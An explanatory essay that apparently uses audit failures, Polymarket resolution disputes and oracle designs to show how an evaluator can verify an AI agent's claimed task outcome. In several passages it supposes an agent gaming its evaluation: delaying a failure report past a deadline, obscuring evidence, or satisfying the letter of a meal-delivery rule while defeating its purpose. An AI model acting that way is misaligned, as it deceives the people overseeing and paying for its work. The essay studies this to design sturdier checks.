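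A direct request confirms nothing if it goes to the wrong person. Fortune (2020) recounts that Parmalat, an Italian company that collapsed in 2003, had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers. An evaluator who phones the number in the agent's report takes the same risk. In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB said its inspections and enforcement cases continued to find auditors who had failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

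Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 and disclosed that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. It had claimed to hold up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, people with first-hand knowledge said that its auditor, EY, did not check directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, although auditors already routinely asked banks directly.

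The trustee was formally an outside party, so EY had external confirmation of a kind. The Irish Times (2023) reports that a statement from the trustee nearly exposed the accounts in March 2016. Wirecard's managers rushed to find an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws.

A special investigator for the German parliament later examined the 2018 audit. He found that EY appeared to have validated revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from Wirecard's business partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. None of EY's several records came from the bank, and more records from the same sources would have done little to reduce the chance of error.

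### Signed receipts and attested web sessions

Cryptography can show some facts about where a record came from. To sign an invoice, the caterer's computer combines the text with a secret key and produces a signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the text changes, so a valid signature shows that someone with the caterer's key signed exactly this text. The agent cannot change a signed invoice from 150 meals to 200 without invalidating the signature, and the caterer will find it hard to deny having issued the original.

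But the caterer can sign a false invoice as easily as a true one. Zhu and Cai make a similar distinction about agents' credentials: authentication can establish an agent's identity, and a signature can protect its description of its abilities from alteration, but neither shows that the agent is competent.

An ordinary recording of a web session proves little to an outsider. The browser and the website encrypt their messages with keys they both hold, so the browser's owner could fabricate a page that appears to come from the site. In an attested web session, a third party takes part while the connection is open. Under TLSNotary, one such protocol, the third party holds a share of the keys, so the browser's owner cannot forge the site's replies alone. If the third party is honest, the result is good evidence that a particular website sent particular content during that session.

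EY would have learned far more from an attested session with OCBC's website than from a screenshot from the trustee. AS 2310 includes a similar check among its examples of what an auditor can do when confirmation fails, which is to view the balance on the bank's own secure site. An attested session with a site run by the trustee would have shown only what the trustee chose to put there.

For the meals, an attested page from the caterer's site would show that the agent hadn't invented the page, but the driver could still have pressed "delivered" in the kitchen. The agent could also attest the order confirmation on Thursday and leave out Friday's cancellation. The evaluator can prevent that by choosing which page to attest and when, much as an auditor chooses which balances to confirm. Even then, a person or a sensor at the shelter has to count the meals for the signed number to be accurate.

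## Writing the question to be settled

Suppose a volunteer at the shelter counts 200 boxes and the evaluator trusts the count. Somebody still has to decide whether the contents qualify as meals, and whether 6:05 is close enough to 6:00. Prediction markets try to settle such points in advance with a resolution rule, a set of written terms that specify what counts as the event, the deadline, and the source used to judge it. Polymarket warns traders in *Resolution* that a market's title only describes the question and that the rules determine the payout.

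A verdict answers the written question, which may differ from what the evaluator wanted to know. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's market on that year's US presidential election would pay out once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never agreed, it would pay out on whoever took office. That rule will nearly always identify the winner of the election, but all three newsrooms can make the same wrong call, and a winner can die before the inauguration. Polymarket treated winning the election and taking office as different questions, and opened a separate market solely on who would take office.

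### The parts of a rule

A full rule has six parts. All six appear in the rule for Polymarket's market on a magnitude 10.0 earthquake, as reproduced on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's markets.

| Part | The earthquake rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An earthquake |
| Threshold | Magnitude 10.0 or above |
| Deadline | Before 2027 |
| Source | The US Geological Survey's list of significant earthquakes |
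| Fallback source | Another credible source, if the earthquake is not on the list by January 31, 2027 |
| Unclear cases | Wait 24 hours for revisions to the magnitude, then use the latest figure |

Without the last two rows, a huge earthquake late on December 31 would leave traders arguing about whether it had to be on the list by midnight.

### Was it a suit?

In 2025, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Under the rule, which did not define a suit, the answer would be Yes if someone photographed or filmed him in one between May 22 and June 30. Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the footage also had to become public in that period, and that the verdict depended on a "consensus of credible reporting".

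On June 24, Zelenskyy arrived at a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* records two readings of the rule. Traders on the Yes side argued that only the press's description mattered, and that most outlets had called the outfit a suit. The No side argued from the clothes themselves, citing the jacket's unusual cut and the missing tie, and also pointed to an earlier ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit.

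Press coverage did not settle the question either. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute*, a community-written account that leans toward No, collected the coverage. Politico wrote that he had "donned a black suit", and PBS used "suit" in a photo caption. The New York Times mentioned a "suit jacket", Reuters wrote of "suit-style jackets", and the Associated Press did not mention his clothes. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

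According to the Kyiv Independent, Polymarket said on July 1 that credible reporting had not confirmed that Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The provisional answer had been Yes, but after nine days and several disputes the final answer was No. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts total trading at $242 million, with more than 57% of it in the last six days, when the market should already have settled. By then traders were betting on how other people would read the rule rather than on what Zelenskyy would wear.

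One more sentence would have settled the matter, but which way depends on the sentence:

- "Yes if at least two of the Associated Press, Reuters and The New York Times call the outfit a suit in the text of an article; 'suit jacket' does not count." On the wording the guide collected, the answer is No.
- "Yes if a named menswear expert rules that the outfit meets the technical definition of a suit." Going by the expert's comment to Wired, the answer is probably Yes.

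The people who settled the dispute used a definition that was not in the rule. Contested markets on Polymarket go to a vote among holders of a token issued by UMA, Polymarket's oracle. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, explains that voters had accepted a technical definition of "suit" in an earlier dispute and then reused it. They took the word to mean a Western-style suit, with jacket and trousers of the same material. A trader who read only the market's page would not have known this definition.

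### Did Strategy sell by May 31?

Strategy, a US company formerly called MicroStrategy, owns more than 840,000 bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether it would sell any by various dates. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the rule that a market resolves to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the market's title. The main sources for settling the markets were information from the company and the public record of bitcoin transfers, with credible reporting as a backup.

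On June 1, 2026, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. In the May 31 market, the price of a Yes share rose from 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm that held Yes shares and criticized the eventual verdict. At 1 pm the same day, Polymarket added a note to the rules saying that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame and that later confirmation "does not qualify". The price fell below 1 cent within seconds.

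Traders twice disputed a proposed answer of No, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. On June 3, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The markets for June 30 and December 31 had already resolved Yes based on the same sale.

The Yes side pointed out that the rule was about selling and did not mention announcing, and that the company the rule named as a source had dated the sale to May. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that some token holders defended the No verdict because the announcement came after the deadline. Galaxy allows that there is a good-faith version of this argument, in which a market cannot resolve on information that did not exist at the cutoff, but notes that the original rule didn't include that condition.

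The text favors Yes. The suit rule shows that Polymarket could require publication before the deadline when it wanted to. Traders also argued that Polymarket would have closed the market on the night of May 31 if disclosure by that date had been the test. That argument is weaker, because trading on Polymarket normally continues until a market resolves.

The 98.6% vote is weak evidence of how token holders would have read the original rule, since they usually follow Polymarket's notes. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) states that its voters had never gone against one. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* contradicts this, but describes following the notes as the standard practice.

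Either of two wordings would have prevented the dispute. The market would have resolved to Yes under "Yes if the sale takes place by May 31, as shown by any company filing published by June 30", and to No under "Yes if the company or the public record confirms a sale by May 31". Galaxy proposes that exchanges label every market as event-based or confirmation-based when they list it.

### When it happened and when people found out

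In the Strategy case, the sale took place in late May, the disclosure on June 1 and the verdict on June 3. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, had to separate such dates to measure how far ahead Polymarket's prices signal geopolitical events. They dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the market's rule. The verdict date was unsuitable because it depends on how long the oracle takes.

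To find that first report, they had an AI agent search twice for each event, and a third time if the answers conflicted. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, which left 208 events. The answers they worked out from these times for each deadline matched Polymarket's verdict in 98% of the markets.

This suggests that for strikes, ceasefires and summits it seldom matters whether a rule refers to the event or to the first report of it, because news follows quickly. The difference matters more when one party controls the disclosure, as Strategy did and as an agent does when it reports on its own work. If a rule counts only failures disclosed by Friday night, the agent can pass by reporting a failure on Saturday.

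A rule can handle the delay by setting two deadlines, one for the event and one for the evidence. The earthquake rule allows generous time for the evidence. Polymarket's markets on US executive orders are stricter. According to Polymarket Guide, an order must appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, or the answer is No even if the president signed it in time. Traders can accept either arrangement if they know about it beforehand.

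A deadline also combines whether something happens with when it happens. One week before the US struck Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, while one with a December 31 deadline traded at 75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that soon. Across hundreds of sets of contracts that differed only in their deadlines, Fan and colleagues estimate that about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, though the margin of error is wide. If the meals have a single 6 pm deadline, food that arrives at 6:10 gets the same verdict as food that never arrives. An evaluator who records the arrival time can treat them differently.

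### Why no rule covers everything

Most rules work, and UMA reported in 2025 that traders disputed fewer than 1.5% of proposed answers. One more sentence in the rules would have prevented either dispute above, but the author would have had to know which sentence to add. AI models given the text of the rules have not been able to predict which markets will end in a dispute. Each new definition also creates its own borderline cases. If the rules say a suit's jacket and trousers must be of the same material, it may still be unclear whether two shades of black qualify.

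Naming a precise source avoids some arguments, but errors in the source can then make the verdict wrong. Protos describes a market on whether DOGE, a US government cost-cutting office, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rule named a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion. According to Protos, that figure rested on false claims by DOGE, so voters had to choose between following the website and answering according to what was true.

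A question's author can also cause this problem on purpose. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), a design for a prediction market without a central operator, describes a hypothetical author who names her own website as the source. She changes what it displays after each round of reporting, so some honest reporters lose money whatever the final answer is.

### Remedies for an unclear question

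Augur adds an "invalid" outcome for markets where the wording is ambiguous or subjective, or where none of the listed answers is right. Every share then pays the same amount, C/N, if a full set of shares in N outcomes costs C. The question's author also forfeits a bond, which gives authors a reason to write clearly. Polymarket has a similar but rare outcome that pays 50 cents a share.

Splitting the money reduces what traders lose to a bad verdict. One trader paid about $532,000 for roughly 700,000 Yes shares in the Strategy market, or around 76 cents each. An even split would have returned $350,000 instead of nothing. But anyone who had bought Yes at 10 cents before the filing would have received five times what they paid, so people with cheap shares have a reason to make a clear case look confusing. If an unclear verdict earns half pay, an agent that expects to fail has the same reason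 to obscure the evidence. When the verdict is unclear, an evaluator could instead cover the agent's documented costs and pay no fee.

Polymarket relies more on clarifications, which are notes added to a rule after trading has begun. UMA defends them as a way to handle surprises, such as a candidate who drops out, and to stop people from exploiting loopholes. Critics object that they change the bet. Polymarket's own documentation rules out changes to the "fundamental intent" of a question, but traders accused Polymarket of making one in the Strategy market. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes an earlier dispute, over a military strike, in which Polymarket had taken the opposite position. It announced then that information published after the deadline could still count, so a trader who relied on that precedent would have bought Yes in the Strategy market.

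The timing of a clarification matters most. Issuing one before anyone knows which side it favors is ordinary rule-writing, but Polymarket effectively picked the winner by issuing its note after the filing was public. Polymarket sometimes announces in advance the hour at which it may issue a clarification, and cancels outstanding orders at that time. This protects people whose orders have not gone through, but not those who already hold shares. On rare occasions it promises at the outset not to clarify, which keeps the terms of the bet fixed and leaves voters to resolve any gaps.

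The remaining remedy is to ask what the rule was for. UMA's voters consider the "spirit of the market", meaning what a reasonable participant would have understood at the start. In a bet on whether someone ate a sandwich, for example, most people would assume that a hot dog doesn't count. This works when everybody shares the same understanding, but in the suit market they did not, and traders on opposite sides have no common purpose. An evaluator does have a purpose and can write it down before the agent starts, so this remedy probably works better for evaluating agents than for settling markets.

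### A rule for 200 meals

A loose rule might be: "The agent succeeds if it gets 200 meals to the shelter by Friday." It allows cereal bars, it allows a delivery at 11:59 pm, and it doesn't exclude the agent's own report as the source. A tight rule fills in the six parts:

- **Event:** a caterer hands over hot, freshly cooked main courses to staff at the shelter.
- **Threshold:** at least 200 separate portions of 400 grams or more.
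- **Deadline:** 6 pm on Friday, local time. Evidence can arrive until noon on Monday.
- **Source:** the shelter manager's own count, sent directly to the evaluator.
- **Fallback source:** the shelter's kitchen log, if the manager does not reply.
- **Unclear cases:** the evaluator covers the caterer's bill, pays no fee, and records the verdict as open.

An agent looking for the cheapest slot could meet all of these requirements by having the meals delivered at 7 am. The meals would arrive hot and the manager would count 200, but they would no longer be safe to eat by dinner. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring delivery after 5 pm.

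Other failures are harder to exclude. Suppose a local church already pays a caterer to bring the shelter 200 hot dinners every Friday. The agent offers to take over the bill, and the church accepts. The right food arrives on time and the manager counts it honestly, but the shelter has no more food than it would have had anyway. No description of the delivery can rule this out, because the failure depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

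The evaluator could add a sentence stating the purpose: "The aim is to provide 200 dinners that the shelter would not otherwise have had, and a delivery that defeats this aim does not count." That covers both the 7 am delivery and the church's dinners. It also gives the evaluator an excuse to refuse payment for a delivery it regrets ordering, so the operator will want somebody else to decide when the sentence applies.

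## Oracle designs: who declares the outcome

Even a well-written resolution rule needs someone to apply it. Kalshi and Polymarket use three arrangements between them: a network of computers reports a number, the exchange rules on its own contracts, or token holders vote when traders dispute an answer.

### A number from many machines

Chainlink is a network of separately run computers, called nodes, that supply outside data to smart contracts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two layers, in which the nodes collect the data outside the blockchain and a contract on the blockchain combines their answers.

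A common way to combine answers is to take the median. Suppose seven nodes report the price of bitcoin. Five report figures close to $90,000, and an attacker has made the other two report $200,000. The median is the fourth-highest figure, so it is still close to $90,000. The attacker would need to control four of the seven nodes to choose the answer.

Polymarket uses a Chainlink price feed to resolve markets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall over a set period, such as an hour. Polymarket says the feed supplies an average price at the start and another at the end. The market resolves to "Up" if the second average at least equals the first, and to "Down" otherwise. Averaging reduces the effect of brief jumps. If the price is $90,000 for 50 seconds and $90,600 for 10 seconds, the one-minute average is $90,100.

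With a feed like this, the verdict is quick and cheap, the same readings always produce the same answer, and there is nobody to persuade. Chainlink's designers have also proposed a deposit system in which, according to Kota, the bribe needed to corrupt the network grows faster than the total deposits.

But adding nodes protects only against faults in the nodes. If all seven take their price from one exchange, an error there reaches all seven, just as an error in a caterer's app can reach all ten records copied from it. The network also needs a measurable outcome. Kota considers it a poor fit for subjective or ambiguous outcomes, and price feeds could not have determined whether Zelenskyy wore a suit.

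### An exchange that rules on its own contracts

At Kalshi, an operations team checks each outcome against the source named in the contract, such as a government statistic or a league's official result. According to Kota, ambiguous cases go to an Outcome Review Committee. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets.

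This design lets traders and the regulator know who made the decision, and a staff member can deal with situations that no formula anticipated. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario. The previous section gives reasons to doubt that anyone can do this, but a company that has to rule on its own wording still has a reason to write it carefully.

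The drawback is that everyone has to trust one company. Kota adds that an internal team can't keep up with the thousands of simultaneous markets on decentralized platforms. Kalshi's rapid growth makes that claim less convincing, although trading volume doesn't show how many hard cases reach the committee. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither Kalshi nor Polymarket has got resolution right, and that both need to be much more open about how they resolve markets.

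### An answer that stands unless someone objects

Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts an answer unless somebody disputes it in time. Anyone who proposes or disputes an answer posts a bond, which they lose if they turn out to be wrong. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022, and that using outside adjudicators strengthened its argument that US regulators had no jurisdiction over it. Polymarket's newer US exchange does not use UMA.

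The procedure has five steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750.
2. A two-hour challenge window opens. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. Anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. The first dispute leads to a new proposal and a new window.
4. A second dispute sends the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. They debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote over about two days.
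5. The winner of the dispute gets back their own bond and half of the loser's.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. The first disputed proposal also goes to a vote, but OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the contracts linking UMA to the new version of Polymarket, explains that this vote doesn't bind the market, which follows the replacement round instead.

The bonds discourage careless disputes by people with no bet on the market. Such a disputer gains $375 by winning and forfeits a $750 bond by losing, so disputing breaks even at a two-thirds chance of winning. But a trader who would also gain $50,000 from a different verdict breaks even at a chance of about 1.5%.

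Anyone used to be able to propose an outcome. In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025), which introduced a managed version of the oracle. This version lets Polymarket change the bond, the length of the window and the list of permitted proposers. Any upgrade to the contract needs the consent of both Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Risk Labs also maintains the default list of proposers. To qualify under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Polymarket still describes proposing as open to anyone in its documentation, but this is true only of markets where it hasn't applied a list. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome.

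The list seems to have reduced mistakes. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% between August and the first month of enforcement. Comparing two months can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of markets, but excluding inaccurate proposers probably made some difference.

### Voting for what others will vote for

To vote, a token holder must first stake tokens by locking them in UMA's contract. Each staked token carries one vote. Voters submit scrambled ballots during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's guide to the voting system, a result requires at least 5 million tokens to vote and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to another round, and voters can delete it after four failed rounds.

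Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or misses the vote, forfeits 0.1% of their stake to the voters on the winning side. Voters also earn a steady return for staking, whichever way they vote.

UMA has no separate record of the truth, so it counts the answer that wins the vote as the correct one. It relies on the theory of Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which are answers that people choose because they expect others to choose them too. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station. In an oracle vote, the most obvious answer is usually the true one, and it pays to vote truthfully if you expect the other voters to do the same.

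UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) makes the fullest case for the design. Anyone with capital can take part, so no committee controls the outcome. Most questions never need a vote, because proposers expect somebody to catch a false answer. UMA points out that people rarely dispute answers, and its examples include the Polymarket contract on the 2024 US presidential election. This is a strong argument for using bonds and challenge windows on questions with obvious answers, but it doesn't show how well voters handle questions with less obvious answers.

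UMA claimed in an April 2025 post that its voters converged on the same answer in 99.6% of the Polymarket questions that reached a vote, but its arithmetic doesn't support this. UMA starts from the 2% of answers that were disputed and estimates that more than 80% of those disputes concerned timing. That leaves about 0.4% of all answers with a dispute over substance. The remaining 99.6% is the share of all answers without such a dispute, not the share of votes that ended in agreement. Agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy anyway, because the system pays voters to agree.

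Another weakness of the theory is that voting for a false answer also pays if everyone expects it to win, so the truth wins only when voters expect each other to vote for it. In Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side*, critics argue that voters who think large holders will decide the result feel pressure to follow them, even against their own judgment.

The workload probably adds to that pressure. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, or about 11 a day. With a penalty of 0.1% per missed vote, a staker who missed them all would have lost about 30% of the stake in a month, while the return for staking was about 20% a year. A staker facing 11 questions a day has good reason to find out how the large holders are voting and copy them.

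### A bribe that costs nothing

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to exploit this kind of voting. A briber promises to pay people who vote for a false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 UMA tokens, worth $51,000 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents. Ending up on the losing side costs the voter 100 tokens, or $51. The briber offers $60. The table shows the voter's gain or loss, excluding the small share of other people's penalties that goes to the winning side.

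| The voter's choice | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $0 | −$51 |
| Vote for the false answer, no bribe | −$51 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer, with the bribe | +$9 | $0 |

A voter normally does best by matching the majority, but the bribe makes voting for the false answer pay more in both columns. If every voter reasons this way, the false answer wins, so the condition for payment is not met and the briber pays nothing. The briber must still make the promise believable, for instance by locking the money in a smart contract. Covering all of UMA's staked tokens at this rate would take about $12,000.

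UMA uses secret ballots to guard against bribery. According to Asianet Newsable, UMA argues that a briber cannot verify votes that nobody can see. This is true while voting is open, but voters reveal their ballots afterwards, and a briber can wait a day before paying. Devor matched votes to bets using public blockchain data, so a briber could presumably check votes too.

A better defense is that voters own the token, so their stakes would lose far more than $60 if a false verdict destroyed confidence in UMA. But a small holder's vote hardly affects the result, so each small holder can take the bribe and hope that others protect the price. A large holder can't count on that, because their own vote may decide the result. UMA's voting power is highly concentrated, which probably gives it some protection against this attack, but also means that fewer people have to agree to pass a false verdict.

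None of the Polymarket disputes below involves a known bribe of this kind. Voters who have bet on the market themselves have a simpler incentive.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In early 2025, traders exchanged about $7 million on a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump. The market resolved to Yes in March, although the two governments had not signed anything. They signed a deal about a month after the market's deadline, as Euromaidan Press' *US and Ukraine sign landmark minerals deal pushed by Trump* (2025) reports.

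Critics blamed one large holder. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* cites blockchain records showing that one wallet cast about 25% of the votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* treats the vote as deliberate manipulation.

Polymarket had told voters that Yes was premature because there was no agreement. It conceded that the verdict went against "the expectations of our users and our clarification", but said that "this wasn't a market failure" and refused to issue refunds. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) records that Polymarket defended the voting process. Devor describes another case in which Polymarket thought UMA's voters had made a mistake and did refund traders.

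UMA announced several changes that April, without naming the Ukraine market. It raised the agreement needed for a result from a simple majority to 65%, and began showing Polymarket's clarifications to people as they voted. It held that contentious disputes are usually about how to read the rules, and that its core team should not tell voters what to decide.

The verdict looks wrong, since there was no agreement and Polymarket had said so. Manipulation is harder to establish, because the large holder's quarter of the votes could not win alone. Holders with at least another quarter must also have chosen Yes. They may have thought Yes was correct, bet on it, or expected the large holder to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for voting with the losing side.

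The higher threshold addresses this problem. If all staked tokens vote, someone with 25% of them used to need a third of the remaining votes to get a result, and now needs 53%. Yellow also presents the list of approved proposers as a response to the Ukraine case, but the list would not have prevented it, because it only limits who can propose an answer and the problem was in the vote.

### Judges with money on the case

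In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the previous year's UMA voting that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Having an account is not in itself a conflict of interest, but in over 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

Devor found conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that went to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets on the answer, and those voters always voted in line with their bets. The gap between 36 in 50 and one in five is too large to be due to chance. The two analyses covered different periods and may have linked wallets to bettors in different ways.

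Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove that the bet influenced the vote, because someone who believes the answer is Yes will both bet on Yes and vote for it. A better test would be to examine voters whose bets went against the published evidence. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, offered a different defense, telling Devor that the conflicted votes in the sample were too few to change any outcome.

A large voter can move a market's price without changing its outcome. In March 2026, traders bet $12 million on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they were voting Yes, and the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents without any new reports of a conversation. Polymarket then announced that credible reporting had not confirmed a call. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No. There is no evidence that the first voter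 traded on the announcement, but anyone who held Yes shares could have sold them near the top.

The episode also shows that a secret ballot hides little when voters are free to announce their choices. It suggests that many voters treated Polymarket's statement as the Schelling point, which is not how a system of independent adjudicators should work.

Polymarket's main reply to the criticism is that only about 0.2% of its markets reach a vote. This fairly answers the claim that token holders settle most bets, but it counts markets rather than money, and traders are more likely to dispute large markets. Briefs (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg analysis, reports that 230 contested contracts in April 2026 accounted for more than $1 billion of trading. Polymarket's total trading had averaged about $3 billion a month over the year to February. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some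 of the $1 billion probably changed hands before April and monthly trading may have grown. Even so, contested markets must account for far more than 0.2% of trading by value.

The Bloomberg analysis also found that, of the more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, nine wallets held half of the voting power. MEXC, a crypto exchange, reports that these nine were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they joined. That record alone doesn't show whether they are accurate, they decide the results, or others follow them.

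A voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets where they had money, and UMA.rocks, a group to which token holders could delegate their votes, removed Scout. Scout told the Journal that the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". The point is reasonable, since the people who know most about an obscure question are often those who bet on it. Courts let experts with a stake in the case testify but have someone else decide. UMA's debate period would allow the same separation, but its voting rules don't require it.

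### What it costs to buy a verdict

For a token vote, Williams and Peterson's condition that lying must cost more than it pays comes to roughly

N × P × d > G

where N is the number of tokens needed to control the result, P is their price, d is the fraction of their value that a false verdict destroys, and G is what the attacker gains. UMA has stated its own version, in which buying 51% of the tokens must cost more than corruption would earn. It also assumes that the token would become worthless after an attack, so that d is 1.

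The left side can be estimated for mid-2026. Lee's proposal *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* gives yearly staking payments of 4.1 million tokens and a 20.7% rate of return, which implies that holders had staked about 19.8 million tokens, worth about $10 million at 51 cents each.

| Way to reach 65% of staked tokens | Tokens | Value at 51 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Buy new tokens and stake them | 36.8 million | $18.8 million |
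| Win over people who have already staked | 12.9 million | $6.6 million |

The first figure is higher because newly staked tokens also raise the total. It is about 41% of all tokens in circulation, and buying that many would push up the price. The second figure is the most that existing voters could lose if their tokens became worthless.

The right side is harder to estimate. Suppose an attacker buys shares in the false answer at 5 cents and they pay out at $1. Gaining $6.6 million would take about 7 million shares, at a cost of $350,000. Few markets would have that many on offer, though the biggest ones might. Traders put $242 million through the suit market, and The Defiant gives a figure of $85 million for the disputed Strategy market. An attacker would also gain more from several false verdicts in one round of voting than from a single one.

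So the condition probably holds comfortably for most markets, but without a clear margin for the largest. The trend is also bad, because UMA's own documentation stated that the token has to gain value as the money depending on it grows. Devor reports that the token has lost 98% of its value since February 2021, while Polymarket's trading has grown enormously.

In the Ukraine case, the large holder already had the tokens. Buying them to control the vote would have made little sense for a $7 million market. UMA survived the verdict and still settles Polymarket's disputes, which suggests that d can be well below 1 after a verdict that most people consider wrong. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says that an attacker could probably still sell tokens for something after an attack, and gives this as a reason for making voters wait seven days to withdraw their stake.

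The value of d is probably lowest for ambiguous questions. If UMA's voters had declared the wrong winner of the 2024 election, everyone would have known, and the token might have collapsed. But a suit verdict bought by a group of holders would have looked like one side of an honest disagreement. Nothing in the suit or Strategy disputes shows that anyone bought the verdict. Still, ambiguous questions are the most likely to reach a vote, and they can involve a lot of money. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace.

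Part of UMA's security therefore comes from Polymarket, whose clarifications most voters follow. According to OpenZeppelin, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can directly resolve a market in the new contracts, and ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency procedure for some older ones. These powers make it harder to profit from buying a vote, but they also mean that traders still rely on a company, and it is less clear than at Kalshi when that company will step in. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a pending lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

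Some other oracles try to make an attack more expensive during the dispute by requiring larger and larger bonds or by splitting the token in two.

### What each design needs from the fact

A data feed needs a fact that machines can measure, preferably from several independent sources. The price of bitcoin qualifies because many exchanges publish it. For the 200 meals, the shelter would need something like a scale at the door that reports each delivery. Having seven nodes read that one scale would protect the number on its way to the contract, but the nodes would still report a delivery if somebody put bricks on the scale instead of meals.

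An exchange like Kalshi needs a source that its staff can consult and that both sides accepted in advance. The source doesn't have to be public, so a reviewer could phone the shelter's manager and follow up if the answer was odd. Each check takes staff time, so this method suits a $2,000 order better than a $10 one. It also requires a reviewer whom both the operator and the evaluator trust, or can at least hold responsible for a bad decision.

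A token vote needs public, credible evidence that voters can check independently, and UMA says it can verify real-world events only where such evidence exists. The meal delivery doesn't qualify, because token holders would have to judge from whatever the agent and the caterer uploaded. An invoice and a photo might make "delivered" the obvious answer whether or not it was true. Each voter would then have a reason to choose it, even if they suspected that the photo was from last week.

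## Escalation games: making a false answer expensive to defend

An escalation game is meant to settle a dispute before anyone has to vote on it. To keep contesting an answer, each side must post a larger bond or pay for a costlier adjudicator. Ordinary questions therefore need only small bonds, while anyone who insists on a false answer has to risk more and more money. Polymarket's disputes hardly escalate, because the bonds stay at $750 and the second dispute leads to a vote by UMA's token holders. Augur, a prediction market designed to run without a central operator, allows up to 20 rounds of rising bonds.

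### Augur's bonds

Augur's token is called REP. Under the 2018 rules in Peterson and colleagues, whoever creates a market names a reporter, who has three days to stake REP on an answer. Other holders then have a week to dispute it by staking REP on a different answer, and many people can contribute to one bond. The dispute succeeds if they raise

B = 2A − 3S

where A is all the stake on the market so far and S is the part already on the challengers' answer.

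The stakes on all other answers total A − S, and Augur requires the challengers' answer to end up with exactly twice that. So S + B = 2(A − S), which rearranges to the formula. When the market settles, the winning side takes the losing side's stakes, which are half the size of its own, so a successful challenger always gains 50%.

Suppose the first reporter stakes 10 REP on Yes, and the two sides then take turns.

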